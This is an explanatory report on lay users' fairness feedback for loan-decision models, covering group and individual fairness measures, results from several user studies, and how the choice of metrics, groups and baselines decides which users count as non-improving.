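# Users whose feedback does not improve a model's fairness: how to detect them and whether to discount their input

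## Feedback on fairness and how it is measured

Lenders use machine-learning models to decide which loan applications to accept. Such a model can treat one group worse than another, for instance by rejecting a larger share of creditworthy women than of creditworthy men. Developers have technical methods for correcting this. Some have also begun to show members of the public a set of the model's decisions, ask which ones look unfair, and retrain the model with the answers included.

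The approach depends on feedback making the model fairer, and some people's feedback does not. For *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023) collected judgments on loan decisions from 58 people without a background in AI and retrained a credit model on them. Some participants' feedback appeared not to improve any measure of fairness for any of the personal characteristics the researchers checked. Taka and colleagues called how to identify these people and treat their feedback "an open research area". Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) had described a similar problem in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, and hoped for mechanisms that would assess whether a user gives good feedback or keep bad input out.

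A person whose feedback improves none of the chosen measures for any of the chosen characteristics is a *non-improving user*. Who fits this definition depends on which measures and characteristics are chosen. Taka and colleagues concede that what counts as bad feedback depends on the measure, and researchers have proposed many measures. Identifying such users requires knowing how their feedback changes a model and what the measures count.

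### How feedback enters a model

A credit model learns from past applications. Each one is a row of attributes (income, age, whether the applicant owns a car) with a label recording how the loan turned out. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels closely, and the lender then applies it to new applicants.

If a user marks the model's rejection of an applicant as unfair, the developer changes the label from "reject" to "accept" and adds the application to the training set. Retraining then pulls the model toward accepting people with similar attributes. Marking an acceptance as unfair likewise adds an example labeled "reject" and pulls the model toward rejecting similar people. The feedback therefore affects fairness measures only indirectly, by changing the model's decisions about applicants who resemble the one the user reviewed.

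Taka and colleagues tried this in two versions. One added only the decisions that users had marked unfair, with the labels flipped. The other also added the decisions marked fair, with their labels unchanged. The applications came from a part of the dataset without recorded outcomes, so the label that a user confirmed or overturned must have been the model's prediction. A "fair" mark therefore adds the model's prediction to the training data as though it were a fact. The researchers also weighted the training examples to even out the contributions of the feedback and the original data, because a few new rows among 70,000 would otherwise have almost no effect.

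Users can also give feedback on the attributes themselves, by changing how much each one counts. This is easiest to follow in logistic regression, the kind of model that Nakao and colleagues used:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k)}}$$

The $x$ values describe the applicant, each $w$ is the weight of one attribute, $b$ is a constant, and the model accepts the application when the probability exceeds one half. A user who thinks that nationality should not affect the decision can drag its weight to zero. For each application, Nakao and colleagues averaged the weights that participants had suggested, kept the original weights where nobody had suggested any, and recalculated the decision. They also tested each person's suggestions separately.

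Taka and colleagues worked with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, and trees have no such coefficients. They passed the users' weights to a setting that governs how likely the program is to pick each attribute when it samples attributes for building a tree. That is a much looser form of control, because an attribute with a low weight can still decide a case whenever it does come up. (An attribute's weight is also a different thing from the weight that a developer gives to one user's feedback as a whole.)

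Some researchers instead have participants choose between whole models, and others explain the fairness measures and let participants pick one. Marking single decisions demands less of participants, but according to Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) in *EARN Fairness*, indirect methods like this hide the measures, so people's choices may not accurately reflect what they think is fair.

The developer can retrain the model on all users' feedback together, which produces a *pooled model* (the studies call it the global model), or on one user's feedback alone, which produces a *personalized model*. Taka and colleagues built a personalized model for each participant, adding that person's judgments one at a time in the order they came and retraining from scratch after each addition. A lender with a single lending policy would deploy the pooled model, but personalized models are more useful for diagnosis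 because they isolate the effect of one person's feedback. The two models can give different results for the same user because the pooled model is also trained on labels from other people, some of whom may have marked the same application the opposite way.

### Measures that compare groups

A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or marital status, used to group people when comparing a model's outcomes. A *group fairness measure* is a number that compares the model's decisions or errors between those groups. A made-up example of a lender with 200 applicants shows how the common measures work.

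| | Repay, accepted | Repay, rejected | Default, accepted | Default, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 women | 35 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model accepts the applicant, $Y=1$ means that the applicant repays, and $A$ is the applicant's group.

The *demographic parity ratio* (DPR) is the lowest group acceptance rate divided by the highest:

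$$\text{DPR} = \frac{\min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{\max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

The lender accepts 60 of the men and 45 of the women, so DPR is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, where 1 means parity. Researchers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, a threshold from US law, so this lender fails. Nakao and colleagues call the ratio disparate impact and divide the protected group's rate by the privileged group's. Their ratio can exceed 1 if the protected group has the higher rate, which cannot happen with a ratio that always divides the lower rate by the higher.

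DPR ignores who repays. The *equal opportunity difference* (EOD) looks only at the deserving cases and compares the share of them that the model accepts, known as the true positive rate:

$$\text{EOD} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{men}) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=\text{women}) \right|$$

The model accepts 40 of the 50 men who repay and 35 of the 50 women who repay. The acceptance rates are 0.80 and 0.70, so the EOD is their difference, 0.10. An EOD of 0 would mean parity.

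Errors in the applicant's favor matter as well. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the model accepts, here 20 of 50 men (0.40) and 10 of 50 women (0.20). The *average odds difference* (AOD) is the mean of the two gaps:

$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( |\text{TPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women}}| + |\text{FPR}_{\text{men}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{women}}| \right)$$

The mean of the two gaps is (0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.15, and parity is again 0. This measure is based on *equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as the condition that both rates are the same in every group. Some researchers instead report the larger gap, which is 0.20 for this lender.

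Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds. It can still violate demographic parity. If 50 of the men and 40 of the women repaid, a model that accepted exactly those 90 people would have an EOD and an AOD of 0 and a DPR of 0.8.

The *predictive parity difference* (PPD) starts from the decision and works back to the outcome. Among the people whom the model accepts, it compares the share who go on to repay, which statisticians call precision:

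$$\text{PPD} = \left| P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=\text{men}) - P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=\text{women}) \right|$$

Precision is 40/60 (0.67) for men and 35/45 (0.78) for women, a gap of 0.11. Accepted women repay more often than accepted men, which can be a sign that the model applies a stricter standard to women.

These figures are close to real ones. Before any feedback, the credit model in the first study by Taka and colleagues had a DPR of 0.76, an EOD of 0.14 and an AOD of 0.15 for gender. The results for age were much worse, with a DPR of 0.46, an EOD of 0.39 and an AOD of 0.43. The researchers also computed *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances among otherwise comparable applicants.

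Feedback improves a measure when it moves the measure toward parity. Suppose retraining on one user's feedback led the invented lender to accept five more of the women who repay. DPR would rise to 0.83, EOD would fall to 0 and AOD to 0.10, so the user would have improved those three measures, although the precision gap would widen to 0.13. A non-improving user is one whose feedback moves no measure toward parity for gender, age or any other attribute on the list.

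### Measures that compare individuals

Group rates can look fine while the model treats two nearly identical applicants differently. *Consistency* is meant to catch this. For each applicant $i$, one finds the $k$ most similar applicants and compares the model's decision with the average decision among them:

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat{y}_j \right|$$

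Here $n$ is the number of applicants and $N_k(i)$ is the set of applicant $i$'s nearest neighbors. Taka and colleagues used five neighbors. If the model accepts an applicant and three of their five nearest neighbors, that applicant adds |1 − 0.6|, or 0.4, to the sum. A score of 1 means that every applicant gets the same decision as their neighbors. The score depends on how one defines similarity, which is contentious. It is a single number for the whole model and does not use protected attributes. The same is true of the *Theil index*, borrowed from the study of income inequality, which measures how unevenly a model spreads its benefits over individuals.

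*Counterfactual fairness* does involve a protected attribute. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. The survey *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the condition in full, which with $A$ for the protected attribute reads:

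$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

$X$ stands for the person's other attributes and $U$ for unobserved background factors. $\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}$ is the prediction after an intervention that sets the protected attribute to $a'$. Computing it requires a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else, because a woman who had been born a man might also have had a different job and income. Kusner and colleagues see this reliance on a causal model as the advantage of their definition, since purely statistical criteria cannot show how unfairness arises. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and on what basis they count as close to the actual one.

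In practice researchers often use a simpler test. They change the protected attribute, leave the rest of the application as it is, run the model again and count how often the decision stays the same:

$$\text{CF} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i, a_i) = \hat{y}(x_i, a_i')\}$$

If swapping gender left 188 of the 200 decisions unchanged, the score would be 0.94. Taka and colleagues used a test of this type in their second study. The test is easy to run, but a model that does not use gender scores a perfect 1 even if it relies heavily on attributes that stand in for gender.

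### Why developers ask people without expertise

A developer who wants to optimize a fairness metric must first choose one, and there is no agreement on which metric suits which situation. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 proposed metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use. Asking people to judge concrete decisions avoids this problem at first, because they can start giving feedback before anyone has settled on a definition of fairness.

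Experts may also check too few attributes for unfairness. On a standard German credit dataset, they usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 lay participants whose choices Luo and colleagues analyzed picked 19 of the 20 available attributes at least once. Fifteen participants wanted to check whether the model discriminated by telephone registration. None chose demographic parity, one of the measures that experts use most. For the most common pairings of attribute and measure, the average gap participants tolerated ranged from about 3 to 6 percent, while experts often allow 10 or 20 percent.

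When people can write their own criteria, they move even further from expert practice. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people produced 47 criteria for a credit model. Only 15 applied an existing measure unchanged, and 13 of those concerned attributes that the law does not protect, such as the applicant's type of job. Another 18 were about procedure, such as a rule that the model must not use gender at all. Both samples are small and come from sessions in which a researcher sat with the participant and explained the measures. They are decent evidence that laypeople care about different things than experts do, but little evidence of what happens when a lender retrains a model on hurried judgments from strangers online.

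Research on auditing, in which people probe an AI system for harmful behavior, gives a further reason. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) review cases in which users found harms that practitioners had overlooked. In one, people with disabilities found that computer-generated images mostly showed disabled people as sad, lonely wheelchair users. Five of the seven industry practitioners whom Deng and colleagues interviewed wanted users' lived experience to cover their own teams' blind spots, but said they struggled to use it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that major technology companies now involve outside users in their audits. Noticing a harm is a different task from supplying labels that shift a credit model's error rates, though, so users who do one well may not do the other well. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) also cites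 findings that lay participants often disagree and may reason from folk theories about how a system works.

Nakao and colleagues consider objections to asking the public at all. Users may lack technical knowledge, they may have biases that the model then reproduces, and fairness is arguably a right that should apply to everybody in the same way, regardless of what users think. They respond that excluding users leaves the design of these systems to a small group of specialists and gives the people who live with the decisions no control over them. They want users' feedback to be one input among several, with users not the sole arbiters. A developer could therefore still check how the feedback affects the model before relying on it.

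## What the user studies found

How often feedback makes a model less fair determines whether a developer needs to check it before relying on it. Three published experiments have measured this user by user, all using loan decisions. Nakao and colleagues ran the earliest, and Taka and colleagues ran the other two. Yuri Nakao and Simone Stumpf worked on all three, so the evidence comes from more or less one research group. It leaves little doubt that some people's feedback makes a model less fair on common measures, but it is much weaker on how many people's feedback improves nothing.

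### Changing attribute weights

Nakao and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on 700 of 1,000 anonymized loan decisions from a financial company and kept the other 300 applications for participants to review. The company's own decisions had a disparate impact on nationality (the acceptance rate of foreigners divided by that of citizens) of 0.854, which is fair by the usual threshold of 0.8. The model's ratio was 0.718, so training had introduced the unfairness unintentionally. The model was also not very accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 0.618, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

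The 388 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for online studies. All but 43 lived in Europe or came from there, and more than half knew some programming or had some familiarity with AI or statistics. They spent 20 minutes with an interface that showed the applications, the model's decisions and the weight of each attribute. The researchers asked them only to consider whether the decisions were fair and to suggest changes. Before the analysis, the researchers excluded another 155 people who finished implausibly fast, ignored the interface or left questionnaires incomplete, so careless clicking is unlikely to account for all of the remaining harmful feedback.

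Of the 388 users, 230 suggested new weights, for about four applications each on average. Pooling all the suggestions raised disparate impact from 0.718 to 0.814, just over the threshold. When the researchers tested each user's suggestions alone, those from 115 users raised disparate impact, to a mean of 0.91, and those from the other 115 lowered it, to a mean of 0.63.

An even split is consistent with chance deciding whether each person's feedback helped or hurt. However, the average gain (0.19) was larger than the average loss (0.09), so the mean over all 230 people was 0.77, still better than the original model. The two halves did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality itself.

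Calling the first 115 people improvers is slightly generous, because Nakao and colleagues counted any rise in the ratio, including one past 1. The group's mean ratio was 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so some of these participants probably overshot parity and left citizens with the lower acceptance rate.

The pooled and individual figures also come from different calculations. In the pool, a suggested weight affected only the application it was meant for. For the individual results, the researchers averaged each person's weights over the applications that person had changed and built a model from the averages. This applied opinions about four applicants to all applicants, which could make one person's effect look larger than it would in the pool.

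A further comparison still supports pooling. The researchers used published country scores for six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and tolerance for uncertainty, to divide participants into a high and a low group on each dimension, then pooled the suggestions within each group. The pooled suggestions raised disparate impact in all twelve groups, although suggestions from half of the participants did harm when used alone. The group results ranged from 0.792 to 0.888, with three just short of 0.8. Each participant belongs to six groups, so these are not twelve independent tests.

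Participants in this study also marked decisions as fair or unfair. Well over half of the 2,637 unfair marks concerned citizens whom the model had accepted. Nakao and colleagues did not retrain the model on the marks. They worried that a few new training examples might be too few to change what a model had learned.

### Marking decisions as unfair

Taka and colleagues did retrain a model on such marks, and they checked many more measures. They used loan applications that the lender Home Credit had released for a public competition. They trained and tested an XGBoost model on 100,000 applications, each with 49 attributes. The 58 participants in their first study, 30 women and 28 men, again had 20 minutes, this time to review the model's decisions on 1,000 other applications. All of them marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 participants also proposed attribute weights. They could not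 see how their feedback affected the model.

Of the two versions described earlier, one used only unfair marks and the other used both kinds of marks. The researchers added a third that combined marks with attribute weights. For each version, they computed DPR, EOD, AOD, predictive parity difference and conditional demographic disparity for gender, marital status and age.

Pooling everyone's feedback improved DPR and EOD for all three attributes in all three versions, by an average of 2.0 percent for DPR and 7.0 percent for EOD. AOD improved for all three attributes only when the researchers used unfair marks alone. Accuracy fell slightly, from 66.6 percent to between 65.0 and 66.1 percent. The fairness gains were modest. For example, DPR for age rose from 0.46 to 0.47, still far below the 0.8 threshold.

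The predictive parity difference for gender got worse in every version, by between 23 and 59 percent. These percentages make a negligible change look large because the gap started close to parity, at 0.02, and ended at 0.02 or 0.03.

The pooled results also differed between two analyses of the same 58 people's feedback. Taka, Nakao and colleagues published the earlier analysis in *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (2023), and the later one is in the account they revised in October 2024. The starting model had the same DPR for each attribute in both, to two decimals. Yet with both kinds of marks pooled, DPR for marital status fell by 3.6 percent and EOD worsened by 11 percent in the earlier analysis, while in the later one DPR rose by 1.8 percent and EOD improved by 9 percent. With unfair marks alone, DPR and AOD improved for all three attributes in both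 analyses, so that is the most reliable pooled finding. Effects of a few percent elsewhere may depend on details of the retraining.

In the personalized models, every fairness measure fluctuated as each judgment was added, so the researchers took a running average over all the steps and reported its final value. Each person's figure therefore reflects the model's average over the whole sequence, including the early steps when it had received only one or two judgments, and may understate the effect of that person's complete feedback. Some people gave very little feedback. For example, the one participant whose results the researchers plot step by step in the revised account gave six judgments.

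With unfair marks only, about a quarter of the participants, or roughly 15 people, lowered DPR on gender. Most of them also lowered it for marital status and age, and they often made other measures worse. This is the study's clearest sign that harmful feedback comes from particular people rather than evenly from everyone. The declines on gender were tiny, though, with the largest around half a percent, or 0.004 on a ratio of 0.76. The harmful half in Nakao and colleagues' study had lowered their ratio by 12 percent on average. Individual effects on DPR were larger for age than for gender, at up to several percent in both directions.

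Almost all participants improved AOD on gender, but most worsened it on marital status and age. On age, the average personalized model had a worse DPR, EOD and AOD than the original under all three ways of integrating the feedback. These averages contradict Taka and colleagues' own description of slight improvements on age across participants.

Taka and colleagues do not say how many participants appeared to improve nothing, but they released the feedback and their code, so other researchers could work it out. Their results also give a rough upper limit. When only unfair marks counted, nearly everyone improved AOD on gender, so only the few who didn't could have improved nothing under that approach. The quarter of participants who lowered DPR on gender is a much larger group, so most of them must have improved something.

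The earlier analysis may have identified the smaller group. Taka and colleagues used an algorithm to sort participants into three clusters by how their feedback changed the group measures. People in the smallest cluster slightly improved DPR and AOD on gender and age but worsened both on marital status. The researchers also say that these few people made fairness worse "in all respects" on average, which is hard to reconcile with the improvements on gender and age.

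Taka and colleagues found no evidence that participants' demographics predicted harmful feedback. Age, gender and ethnicity, alone or in combination, had no detectable effect on the DPR and AOD of participants' personalized models. With 58 people, the study was too small to detect anything but a strong relationship.

There is also evidence that demographic groups judge fairness differently. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected fairness judgments on pairs of sentences, many of which differed only in the demographic group they mentioned. It trained language models on the labels from different groups of annotators and found significant differences in labeling patterns. This is consistent with the null result, because people can disagree about what is fair without one group's answers moving a credit model closer to parity than another's. The tasks also had little in common.

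### Showing users the effect

Some of the harm in the first study might have come from people not knowing what their feedback did. In their second study, Taka and colleagues retrained the model after each piece of feedback. The interface showed accuracy, DPR, AOD and the share of applications accepted in each group, for gender, marital status and age by default. Participants could mark decisions only as unfair, and could change attribute weights. They could undo their last piece of feedback if they disliked how the model changed.

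This time 66 people took part, again for 20 minutes. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 Home Credit applications, tested it on 1,000 and showed participants 100. The new model was fairer from the start, with a DPR of 0.85 for gender, 0.71 for marital status and 0.68 for age.

People who could see the fairness measures still made them worse. With unfair marks only, pooling the feedback lowered DPR to 0.83 for gender and 0.63 for age, but raised it to 0.75 for marital status. With the attribute weights added, DPR was lower for all three, at 0.78 for gender, 0.69 for marital status and 0.53 for age. Taka and colleagues considered the changes on gender so slight that the model still counted as fair, with a DPR above 0.8. That is correct for the marks alone, but adding the weights took DPR for gender below 0.8.

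Participants may not have been trying to improve DPR and AOD. When the researchers asked beforehand what fairness meant for loans, 31 of the 66 chose treating people the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, which the researchers linked to counterfactual fairness. Another 25 chose a statement about not disadvantaging protected groups, which is closer to DPR and AOD. Afterwards, 36 responses mentioned using DPR to check fairness and 29 mentioned AOD, but 35 described looking through applications and judging by intuition. In 17 responses, participants complained of too much information or too little time.

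On the counterfactual test, the average personalized model improved by 1 to 2 percent for marital status and age but got about 1 percent worse for gender. So feedback that looks harmful on the measures shown on screen can help slightly on another measure that many participants preferred.

The two studies do not show whether displaying the effect of users' feedback helps or hurts. The second study also used a different training sample, fewer applications and a model that was already fairer, and it accepted only marks of "unfair". To isolate the effect of the display, the researchers would have had to show the live measures to one group but not to another working on the same model.

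### Alone and in the pool

Taka and colleagues compared the pooled model with the average personalized model in both of their studies. The table gives the percentage changes from the original model when only unfair marks counted. A plus sign means a move toward parity and a minus sign means a move away from it, regardless of whether the measure rises or falls.

| | Study 1, pooled | Study 1, average personalized | Study 2, pooled | Study 2, average personalized |
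|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, gender | +1.6 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| DPR, marital status | +4.3 | −0.4 | +4.7 | −0.3 |
| DPR, age | +2.3 | −1.7 | −7.5 | −6.9 |
| AOD, gender | +9.7 | +2.9 | −16.8 | −6.1 |
| AOD, marital status | +9.4 | −2.2 | +4.5 | +0.2 |
| AOD, age | +1.8 | −1.8 | −13.3 | +5.1 |

In half of these twelve comparisons, the pooled feedback and the average individual's feedback changed fairness in opposite directions. In every such case in the first study, the pool improved fairness and the average individual reduced it. On age, for example, the typical participant made the model less fair, but everyone's feedback together made it fairer. A developer who had tested each person alone and kept only those who improved AOD on age would have discarded most of a pool that improved it.

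The second study found the opposite pattern for AOD on age, which improved by 5.1 percent in the average personalized model but worsened by 13.3 percent in the pooled model. Including attribute weights widened the difference, with a 6.8 percent improvement in the average personalized model and a 23.8 percent worsening in the pooled model. With weights included, most people improved AOD on age by a large amount and a minority worsened it, so a few extreme participants cannot explain the difference. A developer who checked people one at a time would have approved most of them, then deployed a model that was less fair on this measure than the original.

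In the second study, the results for age also depended heavily on the choice of measure. Based on the same feedback from the same people, the average personalized model improved AOD by 5.1 percent but worsened DPR by 6.9 percent.

Simple arithmetic can produce reversals like these. The made-up lender described earlier accepts 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a DPR of 0.75. Suppose one user's feedback leads it to accept 20 more women, and a second user's feedback leads it to accept 20 others. Either user's feedback alone would raise DPR to 0.92. With both, the lender accepts 85 women, so men now have the lower rate and DPR falls to 0.71, leaving the model less fair than it was before any feedback.

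If an attribute has more than two groups, feedback from several users can also improve fairness in combination when no single user's feedback does. Say the lender accepts 40 percent of young applicants, 60 percent of the middle-aged and 40 percent of the old. DPR is the lowest rate divided by the highest, so it is 0.67. Raising only the young or only the old to 50 percent leaves it at 0.67, because the other group is still at 40 percent. A user whose feedback made just one of these changes would look like a non-improving user on this measure, but two users who each made one would together raise DPR to 0.83.

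These examples assume that the effects of two people's feedback add up. In a retrained set of decision trees they may not, and this could also cause reversals. Taka and colleagues did not test which mechanism caused the reversals in their data.

They do point to one likely contributor, which is that everyone saw the applications in the same order. Many participants therefore gave feedback on the same applications, and the pool contained many copies of them. If the developer includes fair marks, the copies can carry conflicting labels. With unfair marks only, the copies in the first study agreed, because all participants judged the same fixed predictions and everyone who objected to a decision flipped it the same way. An application near the top of the list could then count many times, while one further down counted once or never. The pooled model therefore reflects the order of the applications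 as well as what people think is fair.

Taka and colleagues conclude that the repeated cases make effects much stronger in personalized models than in the pool. The averages do not support this, since the pooled change is at least as large in every row of the table. Individual effects may well be large and cancel out in the average, but then the average is a poor guide to what any one person did. The comparison is harder still in the first study because the running average damps each person's result, whereas the pooled result comes from a single retraining on all the feedback.

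### Limits and later work

All three experiments gave people 20 minutes. Taka and colleagues think the time pressure may have affected the quality of the feedback, and recommend at least an hour. Some people whose feedback did harm might well have done better with more time. None of the experiments brought the same person back for a second session, so their results cannot distinguish users who reliably give unhelpful feedback from those who did so only in that session.

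It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond lending. Every participant judged loan decisions, and the two later studies used the same dataset. Taka and colleagues note that their models were already relatively fair, which left less room for feedback to help. They also had to divide attributes such as age into groups, and a different division would have changed the measures.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not filled these gaps. No one appears to have repeated the experiments, and most of the closest related work does not retrain a model on each person's feedback. Members of the same group have since asked people directly what they consider fair. In the study where 18 people wrote their own criteria, Luo and colleagues computed the results on a credit model during the session, but the answers changed only how participants assessed the model, not the model itself.

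Other interfaces have similar gaps. In the dashboard tested for *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), users can reweight four fairness metrics and see how an overall score changes. They can also object to links in a diagram of causes, but the objections change nothing else in the tool. *FairLoop* (2025) does let users change a model by editing a decision tree that imitates a neural network. Its developers had not yet run a user study, and the tool had no built-in fairness metrics for checking edits.

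The closest thing to new evidence is *FairPlay* (2025), in which people worked together to remove bias from a dataset. In four user studies, models trained on the debiased data improved their individual fairness score from 22.11 to between 0.04 and 3.21 (lower is better), though the models lost some accuracy. Each study ended with one shared dataset, so the scores would not reveal a participant who contributed nothing or who made harmful changes that others corrected.

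## Deciding what counts as no improvement

In the loan studies, the same person often improved one fairness measure and worsened another. Whether that person counts as a non-improving user depends on which measures, attributes and groups the developer chooses, which model they compare against, and the smallest change they count. A developer who retrains after every judgment must also decide whether to use the result from the last model or the average over all the models. Developers should make these choices before looking at anyone's results, because otherwise they could choose criteria that pass or fail almost anyone.

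### Choosing the measures

In the first study by Taka and colleagues, a developer who checked only AOD for gender would have flagged almost no participants. Checking only DPR for gender would have flagged about a quarter, and checking only AOD for age would have flagged most. The researchers contradict themselves on EOD for gender, writing in one place that a large proportion of participants improved it and in another that very few did.

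Whether a user's feedback counts as an improvement also depends on the exact formula for AOD. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines AOD by adding the two gaps with their signs and then taking the absolute value. Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of the men who repay and 20 percent of the men who default, against 70 and 30 percent for women. The gaps are 0.10 in opposite directions, so this version of AOD is 0, while averaging the sizes of the gaps gives 0.10. A user whose feedback closed both gaps would improve the second version but leave the first unchanged.

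Some researchers measure fairness by the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, and others by the ratio. *FairFLRep* (2025), on repairing unfair neural networks, warns that a technique can do well on the difference and less well on the ratio. One measure can even improve while the other worsens. If feedback makes a lender stricter with everyone, so that acceptance falls from 60 to 30 percent for men and from 45 to 20 percent for women, the difference improves from 0.15 to 0.10 but the ratio worsens from 0.75 to 0.67.

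DPR can be calculated from the model's decisions alone, whereas EOD, AOD and the precision gap also require data on who repaid. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks rely on parity of acceptance rates. *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback from Non-Expert Stakeholders* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2023) replaces the missing outcomes with people's own opinions, inferred from whether they disagree with the system. For systems with more than two possible outputs, this method gives exact precision gaps but only bounds on equal opportunity. For a yes-or-no loan decision it gives both exactly, because disagreeing with a rejection means wanting an acceptance. But grading users' feedback against their own opinions would be circular,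 so recorded repayments on applications that no user reviewed are a better standard.

### Why the measures conflict

When the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who repay, a model usually cannot get good results on every fairness measure, so the developer has to choose among them.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for models that output probabilities. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that among people given a 70 percent chance of repaying, 70 percent should repay in each group. The second requires people who repay to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who default. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

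Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions while studying COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants in the US. For a lender, let $p$ be the share of a group that repays and PPV the model's precision in that group. Of $n$ applicants, $pn$ repay, and the model accepts $pn \cdot \text{TPR}$ of them. The number of defaulters it accepts is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ times as large. Dividing by the $(1-p)n$ defaulters in the group gives

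$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women repay, the first factor is 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women. When precision and the true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group, the false positive rate is 0.30 for men and 0.13 for women. The lender can equalize the false positive rates only by letting precision or the true positive rate differ between the groups.

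Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for a related reason. A group's acceptance rate is $p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their acceptance rates differ by

$$(p_{\text{men}}-p_{\text{women}})(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

With unequal base rates, this is zero only when the model accepts defaulters as often as people who repay. Bargh and colleagues invent a mortgage lender whose model does this. A third of the experienced workers in their example repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. The model accepts 30 percent of the repayers and 30 percent of the defaulters in each group, and so 30 percent of each group overall. It satisfies both measures but predicts repayment no better than a lottery. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ, no two of equal acceptance, equal error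 rates and equal meaning of scores can hold together, except in useless models like this one and in perfect ones.

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay a loan, a perfect model accepts exactly those 100 people and fails demographic parity. User A's feedback then leads the model to also accept 20 women who would default. Both groups now have a 60% acceptance rate, but the model makes 20 errors, all among women.

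| | Perfect model | After user A's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Men accepted | 60, all repay | 60, all repay |
| Women accepted | 40, all repay | 60, of whom 20 default |
| DPR | 0.67 | 1 |
| EOD | 0 | 0 |
| AOD | 0 | 0.17 |
| Precision gap | 0 | 0.33 |

A third of the 60 women who default now get loans, but none of the men who default do, so AOD is half of 0.33. Precision is still 1 for men but has dropped to 0.67 for women.

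Suppose the lender had started with the second model, and user B's feedback led it to reject those 20 women again. DPR would fall from 1 to 0.67, so a developer who checked only DPR would call B harmful. AOD and the precision gap would both return to 0, so a developer who checked either would call B helpful and A harmful. A developer who checked only EOD would conclude that neither user had any effect.

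These theorems limit how fair a model can be on several measures at once, but a model far from that limit can improve on several together. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) required only approximate equality between groups, allowing gaps of up to 5 percentage points in precision and in both error rates. They found many feasible combinations of the three measures as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points. On a Taiwanese loan dataset, where default rates for men and women were 3.3 points apart, they could meet all three conditions however many people they selected. On a diabetes dataset with a 45-point gap in base rates, they could do so only when selecting 5 to 10 percent of people.

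Their search used the known outcomes to pick people, so it shows that such selections exist, but not whether a lender could train a model to find them. It still suggests that a developer should compare base rates before demanding gains on several measures, because users have more room to improve every measure when those rates differ little.

### Choosing groups and a baseline

How the developer divides an attribute into groups can also affect which users are counted as bringing no improvement. Suppose a lender accepts 30 percent of applicants under 25, 50 percent of those aged 25 to 39 and 60 percent of those 40 or over, with equal numbers in each group. A user's feedback raises the middle group's rate to 60 percent. DPR stays at 0.50 because the lowest and highest rates have not changed. If the developer had merged the two younger groups, DPR would have risen from 0.67 to 0.75.

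If a user needs to improve only one fairness measure for one attribute to pass, checking more attributes makes passing easier. The first study by Taka and colleagues used five group measures and three attributes, which gave each participant 15 chances to pass, some of which could succeed by luck. But the list of attributes can also be too short. Of the 49 people who proposed attribute weights, 39 changed the weight of car ownership and 28 changed that of gender. A check on only gender, marital status and age could miss any improvement those 39 people made for people without cars.

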